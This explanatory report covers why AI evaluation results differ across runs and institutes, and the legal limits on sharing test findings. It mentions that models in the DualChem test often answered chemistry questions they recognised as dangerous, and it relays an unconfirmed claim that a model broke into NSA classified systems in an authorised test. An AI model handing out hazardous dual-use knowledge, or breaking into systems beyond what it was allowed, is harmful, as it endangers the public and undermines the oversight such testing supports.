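Temperature greatly affects some models' scores and barely affects others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing faults in real software. An agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another, built on Mistral's Devstral-2, solved 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0. If a report leaves out the temperature, a second team can't tell whether the omission matters.

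Scores also depend on the number of attempts and how they are counted. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. All three figures describe the same agent fairly, so a report has to state which measure it uses.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each set-up ten times, and the best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculated that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026).

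Many testers leave sampling settings at their software's defaults. Masoudian and colleagues made 132 comparisons between four such programs and a baseline. When each program used its own defaults, 86 of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The number fell to 74 with the same limit on reply length everywhere and to 53 with identical sampling settings, and it was still 46 with no sampling.

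### Variation at temperature zero

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. A user's reply therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is.

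The lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were the same, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds now took 42. A later version, in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), was about 34% slower than normal on average.

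Rounding errors matter most when several possible next tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities changed across chips and batch sizes, and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A one-word answer to an easy question involves few such close choices, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens makes many of them, and each affects what it does next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores any steadier, so it is a poor substitute for repeating the test.

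### Hosting and number precision

Open-weight models are large, so many testers pay a company to run them. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by 9.5 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. The contest has only 30 problems, so part of the 9.5 points is probably chance. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that companies also offer different variants of a model and set different limits on input length.

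Some companies store a model's parameters with fewer digits, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that a hosting company may do this without telling its customers. The effect on scores is usually small. When Li and colleagues compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of their three models, the median change in score was 1.7 points and the ranking stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. But the largest change was 20.7 points, and a tester can't know in advance which model and test will have a large change.

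Serving software can change a model's scores even when the weights and precision are the same. In the experiment by Masoudian and colleagues, the serving program vLLM matched the baseline almost exactly for two of the three models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it differed by 2.5 points on average, and the difference was significant on 10 of 11 measures. An institute that checks its software with one model therefore can't assume that it is reliable for another. Before testing GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced two of the developer's own results, which was a more useful check because it used the model being tested.

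### Token budgets, memory and time

An agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model with the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. Only the limits on the machine's memory and processing power changed. Under the strictest limits, which ended a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, 5.8% of tasks failed because of machine faults. With no limits, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the success rate was six percentage points higher.

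Extra resources up to about three times the recommended amount prevented crashes without raising the score significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they made the test easier, because the agent could solve tasks that it couldn't solve before, for example by installing large software packages. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the servers were busier at some hours, but they had not measured this. They advised readers to distrust leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

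Token budgets can also affect scores, since a low limit can cut off a reply before the model reaches its answer. This partly explained Singapore's low first score on school maths in the November 2024 exercise. In the July 2025 hacking tests, a larger budget hardly helped. An institute can check whether its budget matters by running part of the test with a larger one.

### Graders

When another AI model does the marking, its randomness adds to that of the model under test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one set-up 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of agents that use online tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task had the same independent 69.4% chance of success (the average score), the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and it should be lower for real tasks. The grader, which wrote new marking criteria on every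 run, is a likely reason for the extra variation, but 23 runs are too few to measure the excess precisely.

Graders also change over time. *CARE-MH* (2026) had newer GPT and Gemini models regrade replies from earlier mental health tests, and in both families the newer graders gave lower scores than the original graders had. An institute that repeats last year's test with this year's grader may therefore report a decline in the tested model that never happened. If the company has withdrawn the old grader, nobody can rerun it to check.

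### Changed test data

Test items also change. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench fixed faulty tasks, removed those that had become too easy, and adjusted the limits on time, memory and processing power. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the update removed eight of the 74 tasks and revised 20 others. The changes improved the test, but at most 46 tasks kept their old content, so scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not comparable.

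Maintainers announce new versions of a test, but test data can also change without anyone intending it, as Batzner and colleagues found when they re-ran some old tests.

### A re-run of 14 benchmarks

Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three open-weight models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and compared their results item by item with the published HELM results. They matched items using a fingerprint computed from the text of each prompt and its correct answer, which worked for 39 of the 42 pairs of results.

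The three failures came from Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same product. Both runs used 1,000 items selected from the same files with the same random seed, and the items had the same numbers, but the two sets had no items in common. A newer version of pandas, a common software library for handling tables, had put the rows in a different order before the random selection. The researchers confirmed this by running the test with the old version. If they had matched items by number, they would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions.

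Pythia's results differed most on a test of reasoning in ordinary language. Its published replies were empty and scored zero, while its new replies contained text and scored low but above zero. HELM ends a reply at the first line break, and Pythia's original replies began with one, so HELM cut off all their text. The published run seems to have used the hosting company Together AI, whereas the new run used Hugging Face's software. The researchers could see the empty replies in the shared records but had to search HELM's own files to find the cause.

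On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two runs agreed on 92.2% of the scores for Pythia, 92.0% for Vicuna and 92.7% for Falcon. The test uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a probability p of getting an item right on each run, then:

probability that two runs agree = p² + (1 − p)²

If the model had a 4% chance of answering each item correctly, two runs would agree on 92.3% of items, almost always because both were wrong. Real items vary in difficulty, which raises the agreement further. The published files also held one reply per item while the new ones held five, so the two runs were not quite identical. The researchers concluded that random sampling could explain the 92%. A second team should therefore not expect 100% agreement on a test like this, even if it does everything right.

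Some smaller disagreements remained, mainly in Pythia's results, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

All three models date from 2023, like LLaMA 65B and Llama-2, and OPT is a year older. They are far weaker than any model an institute would test for dangerous abilities now. But the reordered rows, the rule about line breaks and the choice of denominator all belong to the software around the model, and could distort GPT-6 Astra's scores in the same way. Sensitivity to the prompt and the scoring method may change with the model. When Li and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 32-billion one, the spread of scores across four basic set-ups shrank to under seven points on three benchmarks but grew from 49 to 63 points on TruthfulQA. So a bigger model doesn't always reduce the spread, and tests of agents add problems with memory, time and graders that a multiple-choice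 exam doesn't have.

### Two institutes report 83 and 87

Suppose two institutes each test a model on 100 items, and one reports 83 correct and the other 87. Before anyone looks for a cause, they should find out whether chance could explain the gap. A common method is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. For an observed rate p on n items, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

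interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval for a score of 83 is about 74% to 89%, and for 87 it is about 79% to 92%, so the two mostly overlap. If the two true rates were the same, at about 85%, the scores would still differ by four points or more about 49% of the time.

If the true rates really are 83% and 87%, the institutes need many more items to show it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each would need:

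n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,250 items

Few tests of dangerous abilities are that large. Cybench, for example, has only 40 puzzles.

### Comparing the same items

Suppose both institutes use the same 500 items, and one records 415 correct answers and the other 435, so the rates are again 83% and 87%. A significance test that uses only these totals gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

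The institutes can do better if they share their results for each item:

| | Institute B right | Institute B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Institute A right | 405 | 10 |
| Institute A wrong | 30 | 55 |

The two runs agree on 460 items, so only the other 40 can show which set-up scores higher. B was right on 30 of these and A on the other 10. If the set-ups were equivalent, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would be about 0.002. This is McNemar's test, which Masoudian and colleagues also used to compare their serving programs.

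The totals alone aren't enough to calculate this result, because many different tables have the same totals. The same 415 and 435 could come from 128 disagreements, with 74 favouring B and 54 favouring A. That is roughly the split you would expect if the two institutes' results on each item were independent, and the paired test would then also give about 0.08. Two runs of the same model tend to get the same items right, so the paired test is usually much more sensitive. With disagreement on 8% of items, as in the table, about 390 shared items would give an 80% chance of detecting the four-point gap, compared with 1,250 items for each institute if they used separate sets.

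A p-value of 0.002 is good evidence that the set-ups differ, but it doesn't show which is better. To find out, the institutes would have to read the logs for the 40 items, where they might find cut-off replies, a strict grader or a service running at lower precision. A single pair of runs could also be misleading if a problem such as an overloaded server affected one whole run, so each institute should run its set-up more than once.

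To run the paired test, institutes need to exchange only a mark for each item and a reliable way to match the items. Entity-Matching showed that item numbers are not reliable for this. Two institutes that already hold the same questions could match them by fingerprint and compare marks without sending any question text.

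## Confidentiality law and testing agreements

Two institutes that compare their marks item by item can usually find out why their scores differ. But developers normally provide unreleased models in confidence, and that confidence can cover the marks, the logs and even the model's name. Whether an institute may share these with another depends on trade-secret law, public-records law and its agreement with the developer.

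Confidentiality can also depend on where information came from, because several countries' laws protect what a company hands over more firmly than what officials find out for themselves. Suppose an institute tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and the model finishes a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The developer supplied the model and perhaps some notes on how it works. The institute wrote the test and produced the score and logs by running it.

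### American law on company secrets

Federal employees who receive a developer's information are bound by the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which makes it a crime to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work" to any extent "not authorized by law". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee also loses the job. The Act has no exception for allied governments, so sending a developer's notes to the British government requires legal authority, just as publishing them would.

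To convict someone under the Trade Secrets Act, the government has to prove that the accused worked for it and disclosed confidential information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors. In United States v. Wallington (1989), a federal appeals court also required proof that the employee knew the information was confidential. A company whose information is disclosed cannot sue under the Act, as the Supreme Court held in Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979), but it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release the information. The Act does not cover a British official who lawfully receives the information, so the protection of a finding sent abroad depends on the recipient's own law and the terms on which it was shared.

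The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask for federal records. Its exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person". In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. A developer's notes on an unreleased model would easily meet that test. Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold such notes, and the Trade Secrets Act usually requires it to.

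The score of 6 out of 10 is harder to protect, because "person" in this law does not include a federal agency. CAISI did not obtain the score from the developer, so exemption 4 would cover it only if releasing it revealed something the developer had supplied.

Congress closed this gap for one kind of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment or data for a joint project, and the government contributes no money. Section 3710a(c)(7) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* treats the partner's information and the project's results differently.

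| | What the partner supplied | What the project produced |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Paragraph (A) | Paragraph (B) |
| Information covered | Trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information | Results that would be confidential if the partner had supplied them |
| Effect | The agency must not disclose it | The laboratory's director may protect it, including from public-records requests |
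| Length of protection | No limit | Up to 5 years after the information was developed, or 30 in special cases such as nuclear technology |

If CAISSI had measured the score of 6 out of 10 under a CRADA on 1 November 2026, it could withhold the score from the public until November 2031. The score probably qualifies for protection because a company would usually keep a weakness in an unreleased product confidential. It would not qualify if the developer had already announced it. Paragraph (B) allows the director to protect a qualifying score but does not require it.

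The rule fits AI testing only loosely. Congress allowed the 30-year period for technology that needs a long time "to reach commercialization", and it seems to have had inventions in mind. An AI model may be on sale within weeks of the test, but a method for breaking its safeguards could stay dangerous long after the model stops being a commercial secret.

### What developers have signed in the United States

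The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It planned to give the companies safety feedback together with the British institute, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within months, and they are good evidence that American law allows institutes to share findings about an unreleased model when its developer agrees. Paragraph (A) has no explicit exception for consent, but information is hardly confidential from a partner if its owner has agreed to share it with that partner.

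CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and described some of their terms. The agreements cover testing before and after release, allow tests in classified settings, and let evaluators from across the government take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. The terms NIST described provide for sharing within the American government but, unlike the 2024 plan, mention no foreign institute.

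The texts of these agreements do not seem to be public, and NIST did not state their legal form in its announcement. The form matters because the five-year protection for results applies only to CRADAs. NIST uses CRADAs for some AI work, including its Artificial Intelligence Consortium, whose members must sign one, but it also uses other contracts. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, which contains the standard terms for companies that submit chatbots to one of NIST's research programmes, relies on different sections of the U.S. Code and rules out using the programme's tests for oversight or certification.

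If a developer's testing agreement is not a CRADA, the Trade Secrets Act and FOIA exemption 4 still protect what the company supplied. CAISI would need other grounds to refuse a FOIA request for its own scores. It might cite national security, but that is harder to argue for a score on a general reasoning test than for a hacking log.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), the Trump administration also declined to publish its AI security framework, which contains the rules the government applies to advanced models, and organisations on the left and right wrote jointly to ask for it. A foreign institute that wants American findings therefore can't see which promises to developers prevent their release.

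### Scale AI and the DualChem test

More is public about the American institute's work with Scale AI, which builds testing infrastructure. The two announced a CRADA in February 2025, and the first test from it, DualChem, came out in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, all involving knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

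Scale tested about 30 advanced models on DualChem. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best model reached about 67%. Models often recognised that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

The questions are a held-out (secret) test set. Under paragraph (A), CAISSI must keep confidential any question that Scale wrote and supplied. Paragraph (B) covers questions produced by the joint work, so one written in October 2026 could be protected until October 2031.

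Both paragraphs restrict the government, however, so Scale could give questions it owns to UK AISI or a French laboratory unless its contract forbids it, subject to any security controls on chemical information. Scale and CAISI could also agree to share the questions they wrote together. DualChem is therefore secret mostly because the two partners chose to keep it so.

There is a good case for that choice. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need tests that models have never seen, because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. Each additional institute that holds the questions also increases the risk of a leak. But if nobody else can run DualChem, outsiders cannot check the 67% figure.

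Sharing part of the test would be a reasonable compromise. A partner that received a random 200 of the 600 questions could estimate a model's score with a margin of error of about 6.5 points if the true score is 67%. That would catch a serious mistake in the harness or the answer key, and the other 400 questions would remain secret. If the partner also received Scale's marks for the 200, it could compare the runs question by question and detect smaller differences.

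CAISI is also looking at ways to run a test without handing over its contents. In March 2026 it signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The work covers evaluations in which models, data or test items must stay confidential. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets the owner of the items keep them on its own computers. An outside evaluator writes a program using made-up sample data and sends it to the owner, who checks it, runs it on the real items and returns only the approved results.

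A foreign institute could use a system like this to run its own harness on items it never sees, which would expose a fault in the first institute's harness. But it could not read the logs to find the cause, and it would have to trust the owner to run the program on the right items. The score might also be confidential, so the method reduces the need for permission but does not remove it.

### British law on confidence

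UK AISI has no statute of its own. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a procurement notice from before the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, describes it as a directorate within the science ministry. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* reported that the tests came "ahead of statutory powers", which Parliament has not yet granted. The institute's own *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

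UK AISI has no statute behind it, so it can't demand a model, but no special Act stops it from sharing what it learns. By contrast, Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 makes it a crime for Britain's competition authority to disclose most of the information it collects about businesses, with exceptions that include one for authorities overseas. A future law on AI testing could have a similar ban and exception. For now, the main limits on what UK AISI can share are its agreements with developers and the general duty of confidence.

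English judges developed the duty of confidence, and the usual test comes from Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd (1969). A claim requires that the information is confidential in nature, that the recipient received it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it confidential, and that the recipient used it without permission, usually to the owner's harm. A developer's notes on an unreleased model meet the first two conditions. If UK AISI then passed them to another government without permission, the developer could ask a court for an injunction or compensation.

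It is less clear whether the score of 6 out of 10 is confidential. UK AISI measured it, but only by using a model that it received in confidence, so a court would probably protect the score at least until the model's launch. A well-drafted agreement would settle the question. The duty of confidence ends when the information becomes public, and a court may excuse a disclosure that the public interest requires, such as a warning to hospitals about an attack that a model makes easy.

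The Freedom of Information Act 2000 decides what UK AISI must tell the public. Four exemptions matter most.

| Section | What it protects | Does the public interest have to favour secrecy? | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | National security | Yes | A log of a successful attack on a network |
| 27 | Relations with other states, and information they gave in confidence | Yes | A finding that CAISSI shared privately |
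| 41 | Information from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence they could sue over | No, though the courts consider it when deciding whether there is a breach | A developer's notes on its safeguards |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | A poor result for an unreleased model |

Section 41 covers only information the government obtained from somebody else, so UK AISI's own scores are unlikely to qualify. The agreement with the developer may not qualify either. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's contract with Ryanair, the Information Tribunal found that terms the two sides had agreed were not information obtained from the airline. The government could still argue that releasing a testing agreement would harm the developer's business, but under section 43 it would have to weigh that harm against the public interest.

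There seems to be no published ruling on a UK AISI testing agreement. The Information Commissioner, who decides complaints about refused requests, has ruled for the science ministry on two of these exemptions in other cases. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), he rejected a complaint about section 43 in a case on ministers' meetings with Amazon. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), he rejected one about section 24 in a case on the 2024 general election, though the ministry released some of the information during his investigation. Neither case is much of a guide to a testing agreement, which involves a different public interest.

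One requester asked a government body for every agreement it had with 14 listed companies, including Anthropic. The UK government refused because answering would exceed the legal cost limit, which for a central department is £600, or 24 hours of work at £25 an hour. It therefore never had to say whether any agreement was confidential. A request for one named agreement would probably fall within the limit.

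Simple questions get better results. The consultancy Valliance asked how many trials had taken place under the government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, and the ministry replied that there had been none, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The memorandum covers the use of OpenAI's technology in Britain more broadly, so the answer is not evidence about UK AISI's tests of the company's models.

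### What institutes have promised one another

UK AISI also has agreements with other governments. The 2024 memorandum with the United States included a plan for at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and possible staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. A month later, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) promised ways to share expertise and computing power and to second staff, and left a fuller memorandum for later. In May 2026, the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* announced a memorandum under which the two institutes will share research findings and information on the abilities of advanced models.

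The Australian memorandum comes closest to covering the score of 6 out of 10, but an agreement between two governments can't release either from a promise to a third party. If UK AISI has promised a developer to keep a score within the British government, the developer still has to agree before the score goes to the Australian government. The British public announcements don't describe any general permission from developers to share scores.

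### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the other institutes lack. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge whether the developer is following the rules when that information is not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

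Article 101 allows fines for refusing such access. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = max(€15 million, 0.03 × annual turnover)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026.

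The AI Office probably can't use Article 92 to demand access to a model that its developer has not yet launched in the EU, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act until a model goes on the market.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information they obtain in their work, including trade secrets and source code. The information does not have to come from the company, so the article probably also covers the AI Office's own test results. Authorities must also delete the data they collect once they no longer need it. This is sensible for security but makes reproduction harder, because a second team that asks for the logs a year later may find that the AI Office had to delete them.

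Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the parties need a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The Act does not define a regulatory authority, but on an ordinary reading neither UK AISI nor CAISI qualifies. UK AISI can't make rules, demand a model or fine anyone, and NIST, which houses CAISI, describes itself as a non-regulatory agency.

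Article 78 mainly exists to protect companies, which suggests that a court would read the exception strictly. The argument against a strict reading is that it would exclude the British officials who are best able to understand the information, since UK AISI does much of the testing for Britain that the AI Office does for the EU, and on the same companies' models. The EU could make its arrangement with a British regulator that has formal powers and let that regulator pass information to UK AISI. The developer could also consent, and then nobody would need to settle what counts as a regulatory authority.

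The Commission must set the detailed conditions for Article 92 evaluations, including how it selects outside experts, in separate implementing acts. For other institutes, the most important question in those rules is whether an expert may use what she learned after she returns to her own laboratory. She probably may not unless the Commission or the developer agrees, because Article 78 would bind her as a person involved in applying the Act.

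The AI Office's power to fine also affects what developers will agree to elsewhere. A company that gives UK AISI an unreleased model has reason to worry that a bad result could reach the AI Office and be used as evidence against it. It may therefore refuse to let UK AISI share findings with any EU body, even if it would readily let Canada see them.

### Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Canada's Access to Information Act requires public bodies to withhold trade secrets and confidential technical information supplied by a company, unless the company consents to their release. The Act has a similar rule for information that a foreign government gave in confidence, so the Canadian AI Safety Institute can offer a partner fairly firm protection. Japan's institute belongs to an incorporated administrative agency, and the disclosure law for such agencies exempts information that a company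 volunteered on condition of secrecy.

South Korea's Official Information Disclosure Act protects companies' business secrets when release would seriously harm their legitimate interests. The science ministry is the regulator under the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, so it has a better claim than the institute to receive EU information under Article 78(5). Singapore has no freedom of information law. Its institute is part of a university, so contracts and the ordinary law of confidence matter most.

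### A French request to repeat a British test

The rules all apply at once when one institute asks another for help. Suppose UK AISI has tested an unreleased American model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and has told its French partners that a report is coming. An evaluator at Inria, a French national research institute for digital science, wants to run the same test. INESIA, the French institute, coordinates Inria and other laboratories, and Inria has had a research partnership with UK AISI since February 2024.

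The table lists what she might ask for and whether UK AISI could give it to her.

| What she asks for | Can UK AISI pass it on? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, the harness | Freely | It is already public |
| UK AISI's own prompts and settings | Freely, unless they reveal something the developer supplied | UK AISI's choice |
| The simulated network | Freely in principle | UK AISI's choice, along with any contractor's rights and security rules |
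| The score before publication | With the developer's consent | The testing agreement and probably the duty of confidence |
| The full logs | With the developer's consent | The same, because they contain the model's replies and perhaps hidden instructions from the developer |
| The developer's technical notes | With the developer's consent | The duty of confidence |
| Findings that CAISSI shared in confidence | With CAISSI's consent, and probably the developer's | The terms on which CAISSI shared them |
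| Access to the model | Not at all | Only the developer can grant it |
| Classified material | Not at all by this route | Security law |

Few of these restrictions are absolute legal bars. The duty of confidence is a legal duty, but the developer it protects can waive it. The other "with consent" rows depend on UK AISI's agreements with the developer or CAISSI. An American official in the same position would face a greater personal risk, because sharing the developer's notes without authority could be a crime.

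The main obstacle for an Inria researcher trying to reproduce a UK AISI result is access to the model. UK AISI typically gets access for its own staff, and lending her an account would break the agreement. She can ask the developer herself, but France has no power to require access. The AI Office might be able to require it after the model's launch in the EU, if the conditions of Article 92 of the AI Act are met, and it could appoint her as one of its experts. She would then be working for the Commission under the confidentiality rules of Article 78, and could not simply add the result to Inria's own records.

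A researcher who waits for a model's launch to reproduce UK AISI's result can buy access like any other customer, but only to the public version with its safeguards on. If that version finished the test network in 2 of 10 attempts, she could not tell whether UK AISI had made a mistake or the safeguards had lowered the success rate.

A temporary posting to UK AISI would solve more of the problem. The British agreements with Canada and the United States already mention secondments or staff exchanges, and a French secondee could run the test in London as a member of the British team, if the developer accepts a foreign national on it. She could check the scoring, read the logs and choose her own prompts. She would use the same machines and the same simulated network, so she might miss a fault in either. She would also still be bound by the duty of confidence after returning to France, and might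 be able to tell her colleagues only whether the result held up.

French law would protect some information taken back to France. The code on public access to administrative documents protects business secrets, so a journalist who asked Inria for a developer's notes should not get them. Even so, the developer has to trust another institution in another country, and it gains little from doing so.

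The argument for letting the developer decide is that access is voluntary. If UK AISI shared one score against a company's wishes, that company might never provide another unreleased model, and others might follow. The drawback is that a company chooses who may check the results of tests on its own product. It would be most willing to allow a second test when the first had gone badly and it hoped for a better score, so the findings that outsiders checked would not be a fair sample.

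UK AISI could reduce that problem by agreeing with the developer on how results will be shared before it runs any test. Its standard agreement could name the partner institutes, allow them to receive scores, settings and item-by-item marks, and forbid them from passing anything to a regulator. It could also set a date, such as launch day, when those limits end. A developer that signed before seeing the score could not later choose to share only favourable results.

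## Security restrictions and hazardous test material

Governments use classification and export control to restrict some test material because of the harm it could do, whoever wrote it. A developer can waive its own right to confidentiality, but it can't give UK AISI permission to publish instructions for making a nerve agent. Governments leave the rest to the institutes' judgement.

### Classification and clearance

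Governments classify information when they decide that its release would damage national security. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how serious the damage would be. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret. To read secret material, a person needs a security clearance, which officials grant after a background check, and a reason to see that particular material. A French evaluator with a French clearance can read a secret American document only if the American government has agreed to release it to France.

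Officials may classify an AI test because the items describe a weapon, because the target is a government network, or because the result reveals a weakness that nobody has fixed. American rules also let them classify a collection of harmless facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts don't. A set of 300 chemistry questions could come entirely from textbooks and still show which steps in making a weapon the government's experts consider hardest.

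CAISI's agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings, so other institutes may never see some of its results. They may not even know which models the US government asks to see first. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily give the government a first look at certain powerful models, and the threshold for selecting them is classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

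Results of classified tests sometimes reach the public as hearsay. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that the head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told him about an authorised test in which Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. No government agency had confirmed this when TechSpot reported it later that month. Outsiders can't compare the claim with UK AISI's results for Mythos on The Last Ones because they don't know how many systems there were, what access the model started with, or how much human help it had.

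### Export control inside a country

Export controls limit what people may send abroad without a government licence. The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover software and technical information as well as goods. They also apply to some disclosures inside the United States. If an American engineer shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Even a conversation or a look at a screen can count. The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

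The engineer may need a licence, depending on the subject and the country. Most technology can go to a close ally without one, but the control list includes knowledge of how to produce certain pathogens and how to develop some kinds of hacking software. Published information is generally exempt, so anyone can give a public benchmark to a foreign colleague, but sharing a secret benchmark on the same subject may require a licence.

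Suppose an American contractor writes secret questions about growing a pathogen and shows them to a visiting British evaluator. If the answers contain controlled technology, the contractor has exported it to Britain, even if the evaluator takes no notes and never leaves the building.

### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government applied export control to AI models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Both use the same underlying model, but only selected partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.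 Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to two people who spoke to Defense One (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He lifted the restriction on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still arranging with the government who could have it.

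Lutnick's order was an "is-informed letter", which Commerce uses to tell one company that particular exports need a licence, without publishing a general rule. He cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows Commerce to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

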